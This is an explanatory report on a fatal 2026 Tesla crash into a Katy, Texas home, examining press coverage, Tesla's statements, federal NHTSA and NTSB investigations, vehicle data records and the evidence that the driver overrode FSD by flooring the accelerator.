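ABC News's headline on 20 June was *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into Texas house, woman killed* (2026). Two days later, a version by Hemingway and Pereira (2026), *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into house, woman killed*, carried a note that the story had been "updated for clarity". The new wording was closer to what the sheriff's office had said. CBS News attributed the claim to the driver, describing a Tesla "which the driver said was on autopilot".

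The loose headlines presented an unverified claim as established and encouraged readers to think that the software had driven the car into the house. The NTSB has since reported that a driver assistance system was engaged, so the Associated Press's opening was correct on that point, although nobody outside the investigation could have known it on 22 June. Later evidence has not supported the implication that the software had set that speed. Justin Barbour asked people to wait, saying "Nothing's been proven yet" and that everyone online was "jumping to conclusions".

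### Which system Butler meant

Court papers that became public on 2 July show that Butler told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode but told paramedics it was on "Autopilot", according to Stempel and Novak Jones of Reuters. Deputies who spoke to him in hospital described him as alert and coherent.

Before those papers appeared, some commentators took "Autopilot" to mean the Tesla software of that name. DaSilva wrote on 23 June that Butler was trying to blame software his car did not have, but a 2025 Model 3 could date from before Tesla removed Autosteer.

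A car without Autopilot can still run FSD. So even if the car lacked Autopilot, that would not show that Butler was driving unaided, only that he had used the wrong name for the system.

People often use "autopilot" for any Tesla automation, and the word had a general meaning long before Tesla adopted it. A deputy who hears it cannot tell whether the speaker means the product or the general idea. The Tesla executive who answered Butler had the title "Vice President of Autopilot and AI Software", but his answer was about "self-driving". Even after the court papers had identified FSD, the local ABC station ran the headline *Driver overrode Tesla's autopilot seconds before crashing into Katy-area home, killing woman* (2026).

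Gaps in Butler's memory are another reason to treat his account with caution. He told investigators that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 in Full Self-Driving mode, but the video shows him making a delivery about a minute before the crash. He also remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen. When he said which system was on at impact, he may have been assuming it from how he had been driving earlier. The car's records are much better evidence, and they identify FSD (Supervised).

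### Tesla's answer

Tesla did not respond to questions from ABC13 or the Associated Press. Its version of events came from two posts on X on Monday, 22 June, which most outlets reported that night or the next day. According to Tesla North (2026), a Tesla fan site, Elon Musk replied first. He agreed with another user that the reported account made "no sense" and wrote, "FSD drives slowly through neighborhood streets and this was a high speed crash!"

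Musk was reasoning from how the software normally behaves and cited no data from the car. His premise is roughly right for 73 mph. Electrek, which is often critical of FSD, wrote that its most aggressive profile routinely drives 15 to 30 mph over the limit, which would mean 60 mph at most on Rose Hollow Lane. That is good reason to doubt that FSD chose the speed, but it doesn't show that FSD was off, since a driver can raise the speed while the software keeps steering.

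Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, then wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" in a residential area by pressing the accelerator to 100%. He said the car reached 73 mph and the driver "had the accelerator pressed even after the crash".

A reader of Musk's post could reasonably think that FSD had not been in use, but Elluswamy's implies that it had been, because a driver cannot override a system that is off. Electrek (2026) noticed this on 23 June and argued that Tesla's own account now placed its software "in the loop". On 20 June, the site had suggested that the crash might have happened because the driver had grown complacent about the automation. After Elluswamy's post, it thought that everything pointed to pedal misapplication, in which a driver presses the accelerator by mistake.

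Other outlets did not distinguish between the driver overriding the system and the system being off. A Bloomberg story in Transport Topics reported Elluswamy as saying that the system "wasn't engaged", but then reproduced his post, which said that the driver "overrode" it. Notebookcheck described the driver as "disengaging FSD" by stepping on the accelerator. FOX 26 wrote after the arrest that, according to records, Butler's claim about autopilot "wasn't true", yet the same article reported from those records that the car had been in FSD mode. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying an updated Associated Press story, was more accurate in reporting that Elluswamy had suggested the feature was "not to blame", a claim about responsibility, not about whether the feature was on.

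An override leaves open the question of how FSD handled the end of the street, which would hardly arise if FSD had been off. The NTSB's notice of 15 July supports Elluswamy's wording over Bloomberg's paraphrase.

When Elluswamy posted his figures, nobody outside Tesla had publicly checked them, and Tech Brew noted that none of the claims on either side had been independently verified. The NTSB has since confirmed the 100% pedal reading and a speed above 70 mph, but did not say in its notice whether the pedal stayed down after the impact. According to the Marquette University Law School article, the agency "preliminarily confirmed" Tesla's first reaction.

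Elluswamy reported the driver's use of the pedal and the resulting speed, but did not mention who or what was steering, whether the car had warned the driver, or whether automatic emergency braking had acted. These omissions don't make his post false, but they concern the parts of the crash for which Tesla's software might bear some responsibility.

### The sheriff's statement of 23 June

A day after the posts, the sheriff's office announced that investigators had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction. ABC13 Houston's *No evidence of mechanical malfunction found after Tesla crash that killed grandmother* (2026) reported that the cause was still under investigation and that the office planned to present its evidence to the district attorney, who would decide whether charges were appropriate. Horton and Newberry (2026) qualified the finding with "so far" in their headline, *No mechanical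 malfunction found so far in Tesla that killed 76-year-old woman*.

That qualification was sensible, because the crash had happened only four days earlier. The statement also addressed only mechanical malfunctions, such as a stuck pedal or failed brakes. It made those explanations less likely but did not rule out FSD as a cause, since software might steer badly or fail to brake even if every mechanical part worked.

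The statement also did not address whether Butler had pressed the pedal deliberately. To determine that, investigators needed other kinds of evidence, including his phone and medical tests.

### The 2021 crash near Spring, Texas

The first account of an earlier Tesla crash in Harris County contained a more serious mistake. On 17 April 2021, a 2019 Model S left a road near Spring on a curve, hit a tree and caught fire, killing its 59-year-old owner and a 69-year-old passenger. Local authorities wrongly said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, which suggested that the owner had let the car drive itself.

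The NTSB (2021) published evidence against this 23 days after the crash. The owner's home security cameras had recorded him getting into the driver's seat and the passenger getting into the front passenger seat. The car then travelled about 550 feet before leaving the road, which takes less than 13 seconds at an average of 30 mph. The owner would therefore have had to leave his seat almost immediately, while the car was accelerating.

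The agency also tested a similar Tesla at the crash site. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control would switch on, but Autosteer would not, and Autopilot needs both. The preliminary report drew no conclusion about the cause. The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage. The NTSB later found that someone had been in the driver's seat.

The local authorities in Spring had no surviving occupant to ask and little readable data. Where rescuers found the two men could have misled them about where the men sat during the drive, because people may move after a crash to escape a fire. The NTSB was looking into how the men might have tried to get out.

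The Katy police made no mistake comparable to the one in Spring. They had a living driver, videos of the car and data they could download, and they mostly attributed Butler's account to him. The errors arose when news outlets removed that attribution or treated "Autopilot" as a precise product name. The phrase "police say" can therefore refer to quite different evidence, such as the Spring authorities' own conclusion or the driver's recollection that the Katy officers passed on.

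Tesla's early account of the Katy crash was more accurate than many of the headlines, at least on the pedal and the speed. The company had data that the public did not, but it also had an interest in how people interpreted the crash and could choose which data to publish first. KPRC reported that the sheriff's office said Tesla had provided data indicating an override. The office's agreement with Tesla about the override was therefore not an independent finding until investigators examined the records themselves.

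## The two federal investigations opened in June 2026

On 22 June 2026, three days after the crash, NHTSA announced a special crash investigation, a detailed study of a single crash. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 24 June. Earlier that day, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, had told Bloomberg that the agency was still considering one, according to Transport Topics. The NTSB planned to examine how engaged the driver was and how he and the automation performed.

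NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls, so it mainly looks at whether something is wrong with the car. The NTSB looks at the whole event, including the driver, the road and sometimes federal oversight, as it did after the Mountain View crash. Federal law makes the NTSB responsible for investigating civil aviation accidents, but it investigates only a few road crashes, which it selects with the states. Neither agency decides whether anyone is guilty of a crime or owes damages.

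| | NHTSA special crash investigation | NHTSA defect investigation | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One crash | A group of vehicles | Usually one crash |
| Power to compel answers | None; it relies on cooperation | Yes | Yes, by subpoena |
| Possible result | A case report without names | A recall, or closure without one | A probable cause and recommendations |
| Opened over the Katy crash | 22 June | None announced | 24 June |

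### Inside a special crash investigation

NHTSA started the programme in 1972 and runs it from its statistics centre, not its Office of Defects Investigation. Each year it selects over 100 crashes for what it describes as its most detailed level of crash data collection. Carmakers, police, insurers, doctors, vehicle owners and the agency's own defect investigators, among others, suggest cases. NHTSA chooses those that bear on current safety issues, including new technology. Because the selection is not random, the cases can show how a crash happened but not how common such crashes are.

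Professional crash investigators then find the car, photograph and measure it, and collect the data from its event data recorder if they can. At the site, they record skid marks and other traces to work out how the car moved, what it hit and where it came to rest. In Katy, the traces would include the marks on the driveway shown in a sheriff's office photograph published by the NTSB. Investigators also interview victims and witnesses and obtain the police report and medical records.

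A case can contain hundreds of data points. Many of them concern how well a vehicle protected the people inside it, because much of the programme's past work was on air bags, seat belts and school buses. Those data matter less in the Katy crash, where the driver had minor injuries and the person who died was in a house.

NHTSA (2022) says taking part is voluntary and lists police, tow yard employees, people involved in the crash and hospitals as its sources. Butler could therefore decline an interview, and a driver facing a manslaughter charge has good reason to. NHTSA can demand answers from Tesla under a separate legal power that it uses in defect investigations.

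NHTSA keeps the data it collects confidential and removes personal information from the case files it publishes. Its description of the programme gives no deadline for finishing a case. The report on the 2016 Williston crash came out in January 2018, about 20 months after the crash.

NHTSA can open a special crash investigation without suspecting a defect, and closing one does not trigger a recall. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) distinguished the new Katy inquiry from a defect investigation. The agency can, however, use evidence from a special crash investigation in a defect investigation or to write safety rules. NHTSA says its studies of early air bag crashes played a pivotal role in the federal standard on protecting vehicle occupants.

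### The record since 2016

Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special crash investigations of Teslas suspected of using driver assistance, Reuters reported in The Straits Times. About two dozen people died in those crashes.

These figures include crashes in which the software was only suspected of being on, and they do not show whether it caused them. One is the 2021 crash near Spring, Texas, on a road where Autosteer would not switch on in a later test. Suspicion is enough to open an investigation, and investigators often have little other evidence at that stage.

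NHTSA opened a special crash investigation within weeks of the North Carolina school bus crash of March 2023, and later included the crash in its defect investigation of Autopilot.

Police1, a news site for police officers, reported on a presentation about what NHTSA had learned from crashes in which driver assistance had not performed as expected. Drivers relied on the technology too much and did not stay engaged. The systems handled sudden movements badly and needed to get better at detecting pedestrians and crossing traffic. Several of these lessons fit the Williston crash. They fit the Katy crash poorly because, although Butler may have relied on FSD too much earlier in the drive, none of them explains why a driver would press the accelerator to the floor.

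### Which crashes Tesla has to report

NHTSA does not have to rely on the news to find out about such crashes. Since 2021 it has had a standing order that requires named companies, now 106 of them, to report certain crashes involving automation. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company must report a crash on a public road involving its Level 2 system if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if at least one of these things happened:

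- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployed.

The Katy crash meets at least the first two conditions, even though Avila was not in the car. For systems at Level 3 and above, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and some that only damaged property.

The company must report a crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it. A news story or an unverified allegation can count as notice. Musk was discussing the Katy crash publicly on 22 June, so Tesla's report was due no later than 27 June. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

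NHTSA opened its investigation before that deadline. It has not said whether Tesla contacted it first, but it noted in its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that most companies contact it directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash. This was one reason it relaxed the former one-day deadline for the most serious crashes. Another was that its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days.

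The agency expects about 3,700 initial reports a year of crashes involving Level 2 systems. It opens little more than 100 special crash investigations a year on all subjects, so it can study only a few per cent of these crashes in that depth.

### How the order treats an override

Under the 30-second reporting window, a driver travelling at a steady 30 mph could switch FSD off a quarter of a mile before a crash and Tesla would still have to report it. NHTSA defended the window in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice dated three and a half weeks before the Katy crash. The agency said the window allows for the time needed to hand control from the system to the driver, and for "mode confusion", when a driver is mistaken about whether they or the system is in control. NHTSA also wanted to keep new reports comparable with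 old ones.

The window is also useful because a system may disengage just before a crash that it helped to cause. A rule that covered only the moment of impact would have missed the Key Largo crash, because Autopilot had already aborted.

The order has no separate category for an overridden system. It counts a system as engaged even if the driver tried and failed to switch it on during the reporting window. FSD was on in Katy, so Tesla has to report the crash even though Butler was controlling the speed. Tesla would also have to report it if pressing the pedal had switched FSD off, unless that had happened more than 30 seconds before the crash.

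A crash's presence in NHTSA's database is not evidence that the software was at fault, because a driver's override is easy to miss in the data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data, describes a field for the highest level of automation engaged during the 30 seconds before a crash. Its possible values are "ADAS" (Level 2), "ADS" (Level 3 and above) and unknown. The Katy crash belongs under "ADAS", as do crashes in which the software drove until the impact. Tesla can describe the use of the pedal in the report's narrative, but it can also ask NHTSA to keep that narrative confidential.

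In April 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to record the level of automation in use immediately before impact (IIHS, 2026). This would identify crashes in which the driver had already switched the system off and was driving manually. It would not help much with Katy, where the recorded level would still be Level 2. To distinguish crashes like this one, NHTSA would also need to record whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

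NHTSA kept the order unchanged in May 2026. It rejected a proposal to stop collecting reports on Level 2 systems, because the reports had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to require independent verification, because that would delay reports the agency wants while the evidence is fresh, and it can investigate further itself. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation and will reconsider the 30-second window then.

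The data are a poor basis for comparing carmakers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Companies also do not have to report how many miles their cars travel, so the data do not give a crash rate.

### Tesla's part in the NTSB investigation

Because the NTSB cannot employ experts on every company's products, it invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to join an investigation as "parties", while its own investigators remain in charge. In the Katy case, the parties include Tesla, whose engineers can explain the entries in the car's logs, and the Harris County Sheriff's Office, which has evidence from the scene.

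The main criticism of this system is that it gives a manufacturer a role in investigating its own product. Tesla is helping to establish the facts of the crash while defending a lawsuit over it. It can also see evidence long before the public does. The Avila family cannot get the same access by joining the investigation, because the NTSB's rules exclude people who represent claimants.

NTSB rules bar lawyers and insurers from representing parties to an investigation, so Tesla has to send technical staff. Parties help gather and check facts, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members determine the probable cause. A party may submit proposed conclusions, which the agency makes public. Parties agree not to release information from the investigation without permission, and the NTSB can remove any party that does.

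In April 2018, the NTSB revoked Tesla's status as a party to the Mountain View investigation for releasing information that investigators had not yet verified. Tesla had published details from the car's data and blamed the driver. It maintained that it had chosen to withdraw.

Elluswamy's post about the Katy crash did not break this rule, because he wrote it two days before the NTSB opened its investigation. Now that Tesla is a party, it cannot freely publish more of the evidence in the same way. If Tesla says nothing further about what the software was doing, the rule may be the reason, so its silence would not show that the remaining data are damaging.

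The safeguards limit Tesla's influence on the NTSB's conclusions more than they reduce the agency's dependence on Tesla for information. Investigators can check the car's path and approximate speed against security camera footage, but they have no comparable outside evidence of what FSD was commanding. An outsider might also have trouble noticing that a relevant log was missing, and the NTSB has to know which records to ask for before it can subpoena them.

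### From the preliminary report to a probable cause

The NTSB promised a preliminary report within 30 days and published it on 15 July, three weeks after opening the investigation. Preliminary reports set out basic facts, which may change, and do not give a cause.

The next major publication is usually the public docket, a collection of evidence that can include interview transcripts, photographs, vehicle data and specialists' factual reports. For the Katy crash, the docket could contain much more about the steering, warnings and automatic braking than the short notice of 15 July. It also lets outsiders check whether the evidence supports the agency's conclusions.

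The final report gives the probable cause, any contributing factors and recommendations. The probable cause can involve more than one party, as it did in the Williston report.

The recommendations are not binding, but the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, must reply within 90 days to those addressed to it. Private companies do not have to reply. When the board met to discuss the Mountain View crash in February 2020, Tesla had not answered the recommendations it received in 2017 after the Williston crash, although the other five carmakers had answered theirs.

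Federal law also bars both sides in a damages lawsuit from using the NTSB's final report as evidence. The ban does not cover investigators' factual reports, so the docket may be more useful to the Avila family and Tesla in court than the finding of probable cause.

In early December 2026, both federal investigations still appeared to be open. NHTSA had apparently not published a case report on the Katy crash, and the NTSB had apparently not released a docket or a probable cause. In June, the NTSB expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, until between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Its investigations of the Williston and Mountain View crashes took 16 and 23 months.

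## What the car's data show

By mid-July 2026, two accounts based on the car's records were public: the arrest affidavit (2 July) and the NTSB's preliminary report (15 July). Both report the accelerator at 100% and a speed above 70 mph, but neither makes clear who or what was steering. A modern Tesla keeps several kinds of record, which differ in how far back they go and how much of them anyone outside Tesla can check.

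### The event data recorder

In most cars, the event data recorder is part of the airbag control module. It holds the last few seconds of data in temporary memory and saves them permanently if a crash is severe enough or an airbag deploys.

US rules do not require cars to have an event data recorder, but they set minimum standards for any that carmakers install. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety that over 99% of vehicles have one. The existing standard requires two readings a second for the five seconds before a crash, covering speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake is on. Steering angle is optional, and the standard does not cover whether driver assistance was on.

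A 2022 study for NHTSA found that five seconds of data is frequently too short to capture critical manoeuvres in crashes at junctions and in those where a car leaves the road. The Katy crash was of both kinds. Two readings a second are also sparse at high speed, since a car doing 73 mph travels about 16 metres between them.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Carmakers asked for more time because recorders would need more memory, and more backup power to finish saving the data if a crash cut off their electricity. In May 2026, a month before the Katy crash, NHTSA agreed to phase in the change from September 2028, with most manufacturers reaching full compliance in September 2031. A standards group from the engineering body IEEE had opposed the delay and wanted recorders to distinguish human from machine operation. The amendment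 changed only the timetable and carmakers' reporting duties, not the data a recorder must store.

Butler's 2025 car therefore had to meet only the five-second standard. But the affidavit covers use of the brake pedal during the last minute, and FOX 26 Houston reported that it also describes FSD running "in the hours and minutes leading up to the crash". Unless Tesla's recorder stores far more than the required five seconds, investigators must have used other records too.

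Reading a Tesla's recorder used to require Tesla's help. After the 2016 Williston crash, the NTSB had to rely on the company and its proprietary software because no commercial tool could retrieve the data, according to a passage quoted in Daily Kanban's *Tesla’s EDR About-Face Raises More Questions* (2018). Tesla released public retrieval tools in 2018, but Electrek noted that they couldn't access its Autopilot logs. *Tesla Made It Easier To Retrieve Event Data Recorder Information* (Cantu, 2021) explained that the software was free but the hardware cost extra.

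For a Model 3 from 2024 or later, Tesla tells investigators to connect a laptop to the car's diagnostic port and run Tesla's retrieval program. Crash damage can make that impossible. For earlier cars, Tesla's *Model 3 EDR Data Retrieval Guide For Vehicles Built After 10/05/20* describes an alternative, which is to remove the centre console and plug cables directly into the module. Police can do either without a Tesla employee present, but they need Tesla's software.

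Investigators also need legal authority. In Katy, Butler gave them written consent to search and seize the car and his phone, according to Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*.

### Camera files and Tesla's own logs

Teslas can also save video from their exterior cameras to a USB drive in the car. Since a software update in December 2025, these files have included driving data. heise's *Tesla*, an article from a German technology site, lists speed, accelerator position, steering wheel angle, brake, turn signal, location and acceleration. Harper Shaw Investigation Consultants (2026) found a complete set of readings for every frame. Tesla's viewer runs in a web browser and sends nothing to the company, so police can read the files without Tesla's help.

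Tesla says the files contain these data only if the car has the December 2025 software or later and a recent enough onboard computer. A 2025 Model 3 has the right computer and normally gets its updates over the air, so Butler's car very probably met both conditions. The affidavit's details about the turn signal, steering wheel and pedal closely match the list of embedded data, which suggests the dashcam files were one of the affidavit's sources.

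The embedded data also include the driver-assistance status, which can be off, cruise control, Autosteer or FSD. heise lists no separate status for an override. If FSD stays on while the driver presses the accelerator, as Tesla's manual implies, a single frame could show both FSD and a fully pressed pedal.

Tesla's internal logs cover more, but outsiders have less access to them. *Tesla's Vehicle Data Report (VDR) is now available to Company Car Drivers* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a summary that Tesla generates from vehicle, diagnostic, infotainment and Autopilot data for a given period. Ordinary owners have to request it and may wait up to 30 days. The Avila family did not own the car, so this option is of little use to them.

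Ryan Zehl, a lawyer for the family, told ABC News that the car also has a system called a "collision snapshot" that sends data to Tesla's servers after a significant crash. He said the family did not have the snapshot and would ask for it, according to KSYL's *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). Tesla published its pedal and speed figures three days after the crash, so it probably received at least some data this way.

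| Record | What it covers | Who can read it | Reliance on Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | At least five seconds before the crash | Anyone with legal access and the equipment | Sensors and decoding software |
| Dashcam files | Video and, on newer software, data for each frame | Anyone with legal access to the drive | Sensors and embedded data, but not the images' content |
| Internal logs | Driver assistance and diagnostic data | Mainly Tesla; owners can request a summary | Nearly complete |
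| Data sent after a crash | Not fully public | Tesla, and anyone it gives them to | Complete |
| Neighbours' security cameras | The car's path and approximate speed | Police and the cameras' owners | None |

Investigators can check the speed from video alone. They measure the distance between two fixed points, such as the edges of two driveways, and count the frames the car takes to pass between them. If the points are 20 metres apart and the camera records 30 frames a second, a car that takes 18 frames is travelling at about 75 mph, and one that takes 19 is travelling at about 71 mph. An error of one frame therefore changes the result by about 4 mph, which is too little to confuse 73 mph with the 30 mph limit, at which the car would take about 45 frames.

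Footage from the car itself can also be used to estimate its speed. *Evaluation of Tesla Dashcam Video System for Speed Determination* (2023) tested a more elaborate version of this method on a 2019 Model 3, after calibrating its front and rear cameras. Some Teslas record extra camera views in an impact, but owners may have to get these from Tesla, according to *Evaluation of Several Tesla Dashcam Angles for Model 3 and Y* (2025).

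Images alone cannot show how far the accelerator was pressed, but investigators can compare the pedal readings in the recorder with those in the dashcam data. If they match, a copying or decoding error is unlikely, but both readings probably come from the same pedal sensors, so they are not independent measurements.

### What the arrest affidavit describes

KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home* (2026) gives the fullest list of what police downloaded: data from the airbag control module, dashcam and other exterior video, and records of steering, braking, accelerator position and speed. Police also consulted an investigator experienced in reconstructing Tesla crashes. Tesla separately gave the sheriff's office data indicating an override, so the affidavit may draw on both sets of data.

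According to the affidavit, as quoted by TechSpot, the driver pressed the accelerator several times in the neighbourhood, "overriding the default FSD speed". The dashcam video shows the car slowing almost to a stop at the stop sign before he pressed the pedal, which is consistent with ABC13 Houston's description of the car rolling through the sign.

As the left turn into Park Brush Lane was abandoned, the driver allegedly pressed the accelerator steadily harder, up to 100%, while the steering wheel turned right. The car hit a kerb at 73 mph and left the ground. Police found no stuck accelerator, floor mat in the way or mechanical fault that would explain this.

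They also found no use of the brake pedal during the last minute. Pressing the brake would have switched FSD off, so the driver did not switch it off that way during that minute. The timing of the delivery and the crash suggests that the car reached the stop sign within the same minute. If so, it slowed almost to a stop there without the driver touching the brake. FSD was probably slowing the car, so the system appears to have been working normally shortly before the crash.

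The rightward movement of the steering wheel is harder to interpret. The car went roughly straight on, and a wheel that has started to turn left has to move right again just to straighten the car. Either the driver or FSD could have turned it, since both move the same wheel. FSD might have abandoned the turn because the car was going too fast. The wheel also tends to return to the centre by itself as a car gathers speed.

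Electrek concluded that Butler had "cancelled" the turn and that FSD had been steering until then. He may have cancelled it only in the sense that his speed made the turn impossible. A firm pull on the wheel would normally have switched FSD off, but the NTSB later said he had it engaged at the time of the crash. A record of the force on the wheel might show whether the driver or the car's steering motor was turning it, which the steering angle cannot show. The dashcam data listed by heise do not include force, so investigators may need Tesla's own logs.

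The rightward steering happened at Park Brush Lane, before the compulsory right turn that the NTSB describes, so it is not evidence that the driver or the software tried to follow the road at the end of the street. ABC13 Houston reported, citing court documents, that Butler did not try to turn away. The car's route did not include the end of the street, so if FSD was still steering after the missed turn, it would have needed a new route within seconds, at a speed it had not set.

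### The speed and the six seconds

At 73 mph, the car had about 5.9 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the 30 mph speed limit, because kinetic energy increases with the square of speed. The NTSB gives only a minimum speed of 70 mph, at which the car would have had 5.4 times as much.

Braking distance increases in the same way, since it equals the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at roughly 0.8 *g*, so the car needs about 68 metres to stop from 73 mph and between 11 and 12 metres from 30 mph. A driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds raises the totals to about 117 and 32 metres.

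Press accounts of the affidavit differ on the timing of the accelerator pedal. FOX 26 Houston and ABC13 Houston reported that the pedal reached the floor within six seconds, while Electrek wrote that the driver held it there for about six seconds. KPRC gives no duration, but it describes the pedal climbing to 100% and the car then accelerating to 73 mph, which fits the FOX 26 and ABC13 accounts better.

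Tesla's advertised acceleration times allow a rough check of whether the car could have gone from rest to 73 mph in six seconds. That takes an average acceleration of 0.55 *g*, the same rate as reaching 60 mph in 4.9 seconds. Tesla advertised times to 60 mph of between 2.9 and 5.8 seconds for the 2025 Model 3, depending on the version. The quicker versions could reach 73 mph in six seconds and the slowest could not, but press accounts do not identify which version Butler had.

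But the car was probably already moving when the six seconds began, since it had nearly stopped at the earlier stop sign and then driven on to the left turn. If it started at 10 mph, the required average acceleration falls to 0.48 *g*, which most versions of the car could achieve with the pedal on the floor throughout. Electrek's account is therefore physically plausible.

If the pedal instead went down gradually over the six seconds, the car would have had less power for much of that time. Only a quick version of the car could then have reached 73 mph by the end, so the acceleration probably lasted longer than six seconds. At a constant rate, a car going from 10 to 73 mph in six seconds covers about 110 metres, and a longer acceleration would take more road. An investigator could compare the 110 metres with the distance from Park Brush Lane to the house to help decide between the accounts.

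Even the fastest Model 3 needs at least three seconds of hard acceleration to go from a slow roll to 73 mph, the speed this car reached. The driver's foot, or something else, must therefore have held the pedal well down for several seconds. An ordinary Model 3 can accelerate this quickly without any electrical or mechanical fault.

### What the NTSB's wording establishes

The NTSB took its pedal and speed figures from "electronic data recovered from the vehicle". Covering Katy News reported that the agency had "independently confirmed" that the driver overrode FSD. That is fair in the sense that the NTSB did not simply repeat Tesla's posts on X, but Tesla built the sensors and is a party to the investigation. The agency did not specify in its notice which record the data came from or who decoded them. It also described security camera footage of the car's path but did not give a speed based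 on it.

Tesla's claim that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash is probably based on the company's own logs, because the federal standard for event data recorders requires accelerator readings only up to the crash.

In its notice, the NTSB wrote that the driver "had engaged" FSD at the time of the crash and "manually overrode" it before the crash. This most naturally means that FSD stayed on during the override. "Had engaged" could mean only that he had switched it on earlier, but then there would be little reason to add "at the time of the crash". The NTSB also does not use the word "disengaged". Together with the pedal reading, this wording contradicts both accounts in which the software drove the car at 73 mph on its own and accounts in which FSD was off.

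The notice also omits how long before the crash the override began, what the software was doing with the steering, and whether the car gave a warning or tried to brake. It contains no finding that FSD worked correctly or that it had a defect. The statement that the driver pressed the pedal is an inference, because the sensor detects only the pedal's position. The inference is strong, since police found no stuck pedal or obstructing mat.

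The NTSB wrote that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation while it determined the probable cause. It had neither blamed the driver nor cleared Tesla's FSD software. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* nevertheless reported that the agency had blamed the driver, not FSD, and that the finding "clears Tesla's FSD software in this particular crash". The text of Condon's Associated Press story was more cautious, describing the pedal reading as only "suggesting" that the software was not to blame.

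Covering Katy News also correctly told readers that the report documents evidence but does not identify the cause of the crash. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) limited its headline to the pedal reading and quoted the NTSB's statement that the investigation was continuing.

The NTSB ruled out Autopilot in its final report on the 2021 crash near Spring, Texas, because the street had no lane lines, according to Fortune (2023). Cruise control would have worked there only up to 30 mph, but the car had reached 67 mph two seconds before it hit the second of two trees. Investigators in Katy cannot rule out FSD in this way, because it works on residential streets.

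The pedal reading also does not show why the pedal was down. A driver who wants to go faster, one who mistakes the accelerator for the brake and one who has lost consciousness with a foot on the pedal could all produce a reading of 100%. How quickly the pedal went down and whether it moved afterwards may help distinguish these cases, but the NTSB has published only the maximum reading. Footage from the cabin camera could help more, if the car saved any. KPRC's list of evidence includes dashcam and exterior video but no footage of the driver at the wheel.

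## Why the accelerator was pressed and whether the car could have intervened

No investigator has said publicly why the accelerator in Michael Butler's car went to the floor. He may have pressed it on purpose, meant to brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on it, or a fault may have produced the pedal reading. More than one of these explanations could apply. For example, a driver might press the pedal to make FSD go faster, then stamp on it again a few seconds later while trying to brake.

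### Deliberate acceleration

Butler probably pressed the accelerator deliberately some of the time. According to the affidavit, he pressed it several times in the neighbourhood, once to get the car past a stop sign, and police found searches on his phone about FSD being too timid. Fisher (2026), in *Tesla driver fully pressed accelerator before crash, according to preliminary findings*, cautioned that the searches do not prove what motivated him just before the crash.

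Impatience doesn't explain 73 mph well, though. Rose Hollow Lane ends at a junction with a house beyond it, and it was still light. A driver who only wanted to go faster had good reason to brake before the street ended, but police found no braking. Nobody has published evidence that he meant to hit the house. If he pressed the accelerator deliberately the last time, he probably misjudged the street or wasn't looking at it.

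### Pedal misapplication

Pedal misapplication causes a very small share of crashes. Estimates of the number vary widely because US crash databases have no code for it, so researchers search the written descriptions in police reports for words that suggest it and then read the matches. *Identification and Characterization of Pedal Misapplication Crashes Using National and State Datasets* (Smith, Sherony and Gabler, 2021) estimated that it accounts for at least 0.22% of crashes in a weighted national sample and 0.10% in North Carolina. Applied to the roughly six million crashes that US police record each year, those shares would give 6,000 to 13,000 cases. Claims Journal (2015), an insurance trade publication, put the figure at nearly 16,000. *Pedal Application Errors*, a study for NHTSA, found only 15 a month, but it counted them from news reports, which are a poor source for crashes that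 mostly happen in car parks.

NHTSA (2012) summarised 2,411 such crashes in North Carolina between 2004 and 2008. About 57% happened in car parks or driveways and 42% on roads. Drivers under 20 and drivers over 85 each appeared about five times as often as expected from their share of licences. Drivers aged 40 to 44, Butler's age group, appeared about half as often as expected. Women were driving in nearly two-thirds of these crashes, compared with 44% of all crashes. NHTSA suggested that women may do more of their driving in car parks or, being shorter on average, may have more trouble reaching the pedals.

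Butler is therefore not a typical case, but the crash has some typical features. Smith and colleagues found that pedal errors tend to cause rear-end crashes or send cars off the road, often in residential or commercial areas. Police repeatedly described distraction, unfamiliarity with the car, trouble with shoes and extreme stress. The injuries were usually less severe than in other crashes, as one would expect at low speeds.

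Drivers who press the accelerator by mistake keep pressing it because they believe their foot is on the brake, and they tend to push harder when the car surges forward. In field investigations quoted by the safety magazine ISHN, NHTSA used event data recorders to show that drivers who thought they were braking were often pressing the accelerator. Researchers have triggered pedal errors in driving simulators by startling drivers with a sudden change in the surroundings. Drivers who did badly on tests of executive function, the mental skills used to plan and switch between tasks, were also more likely to make these errors.

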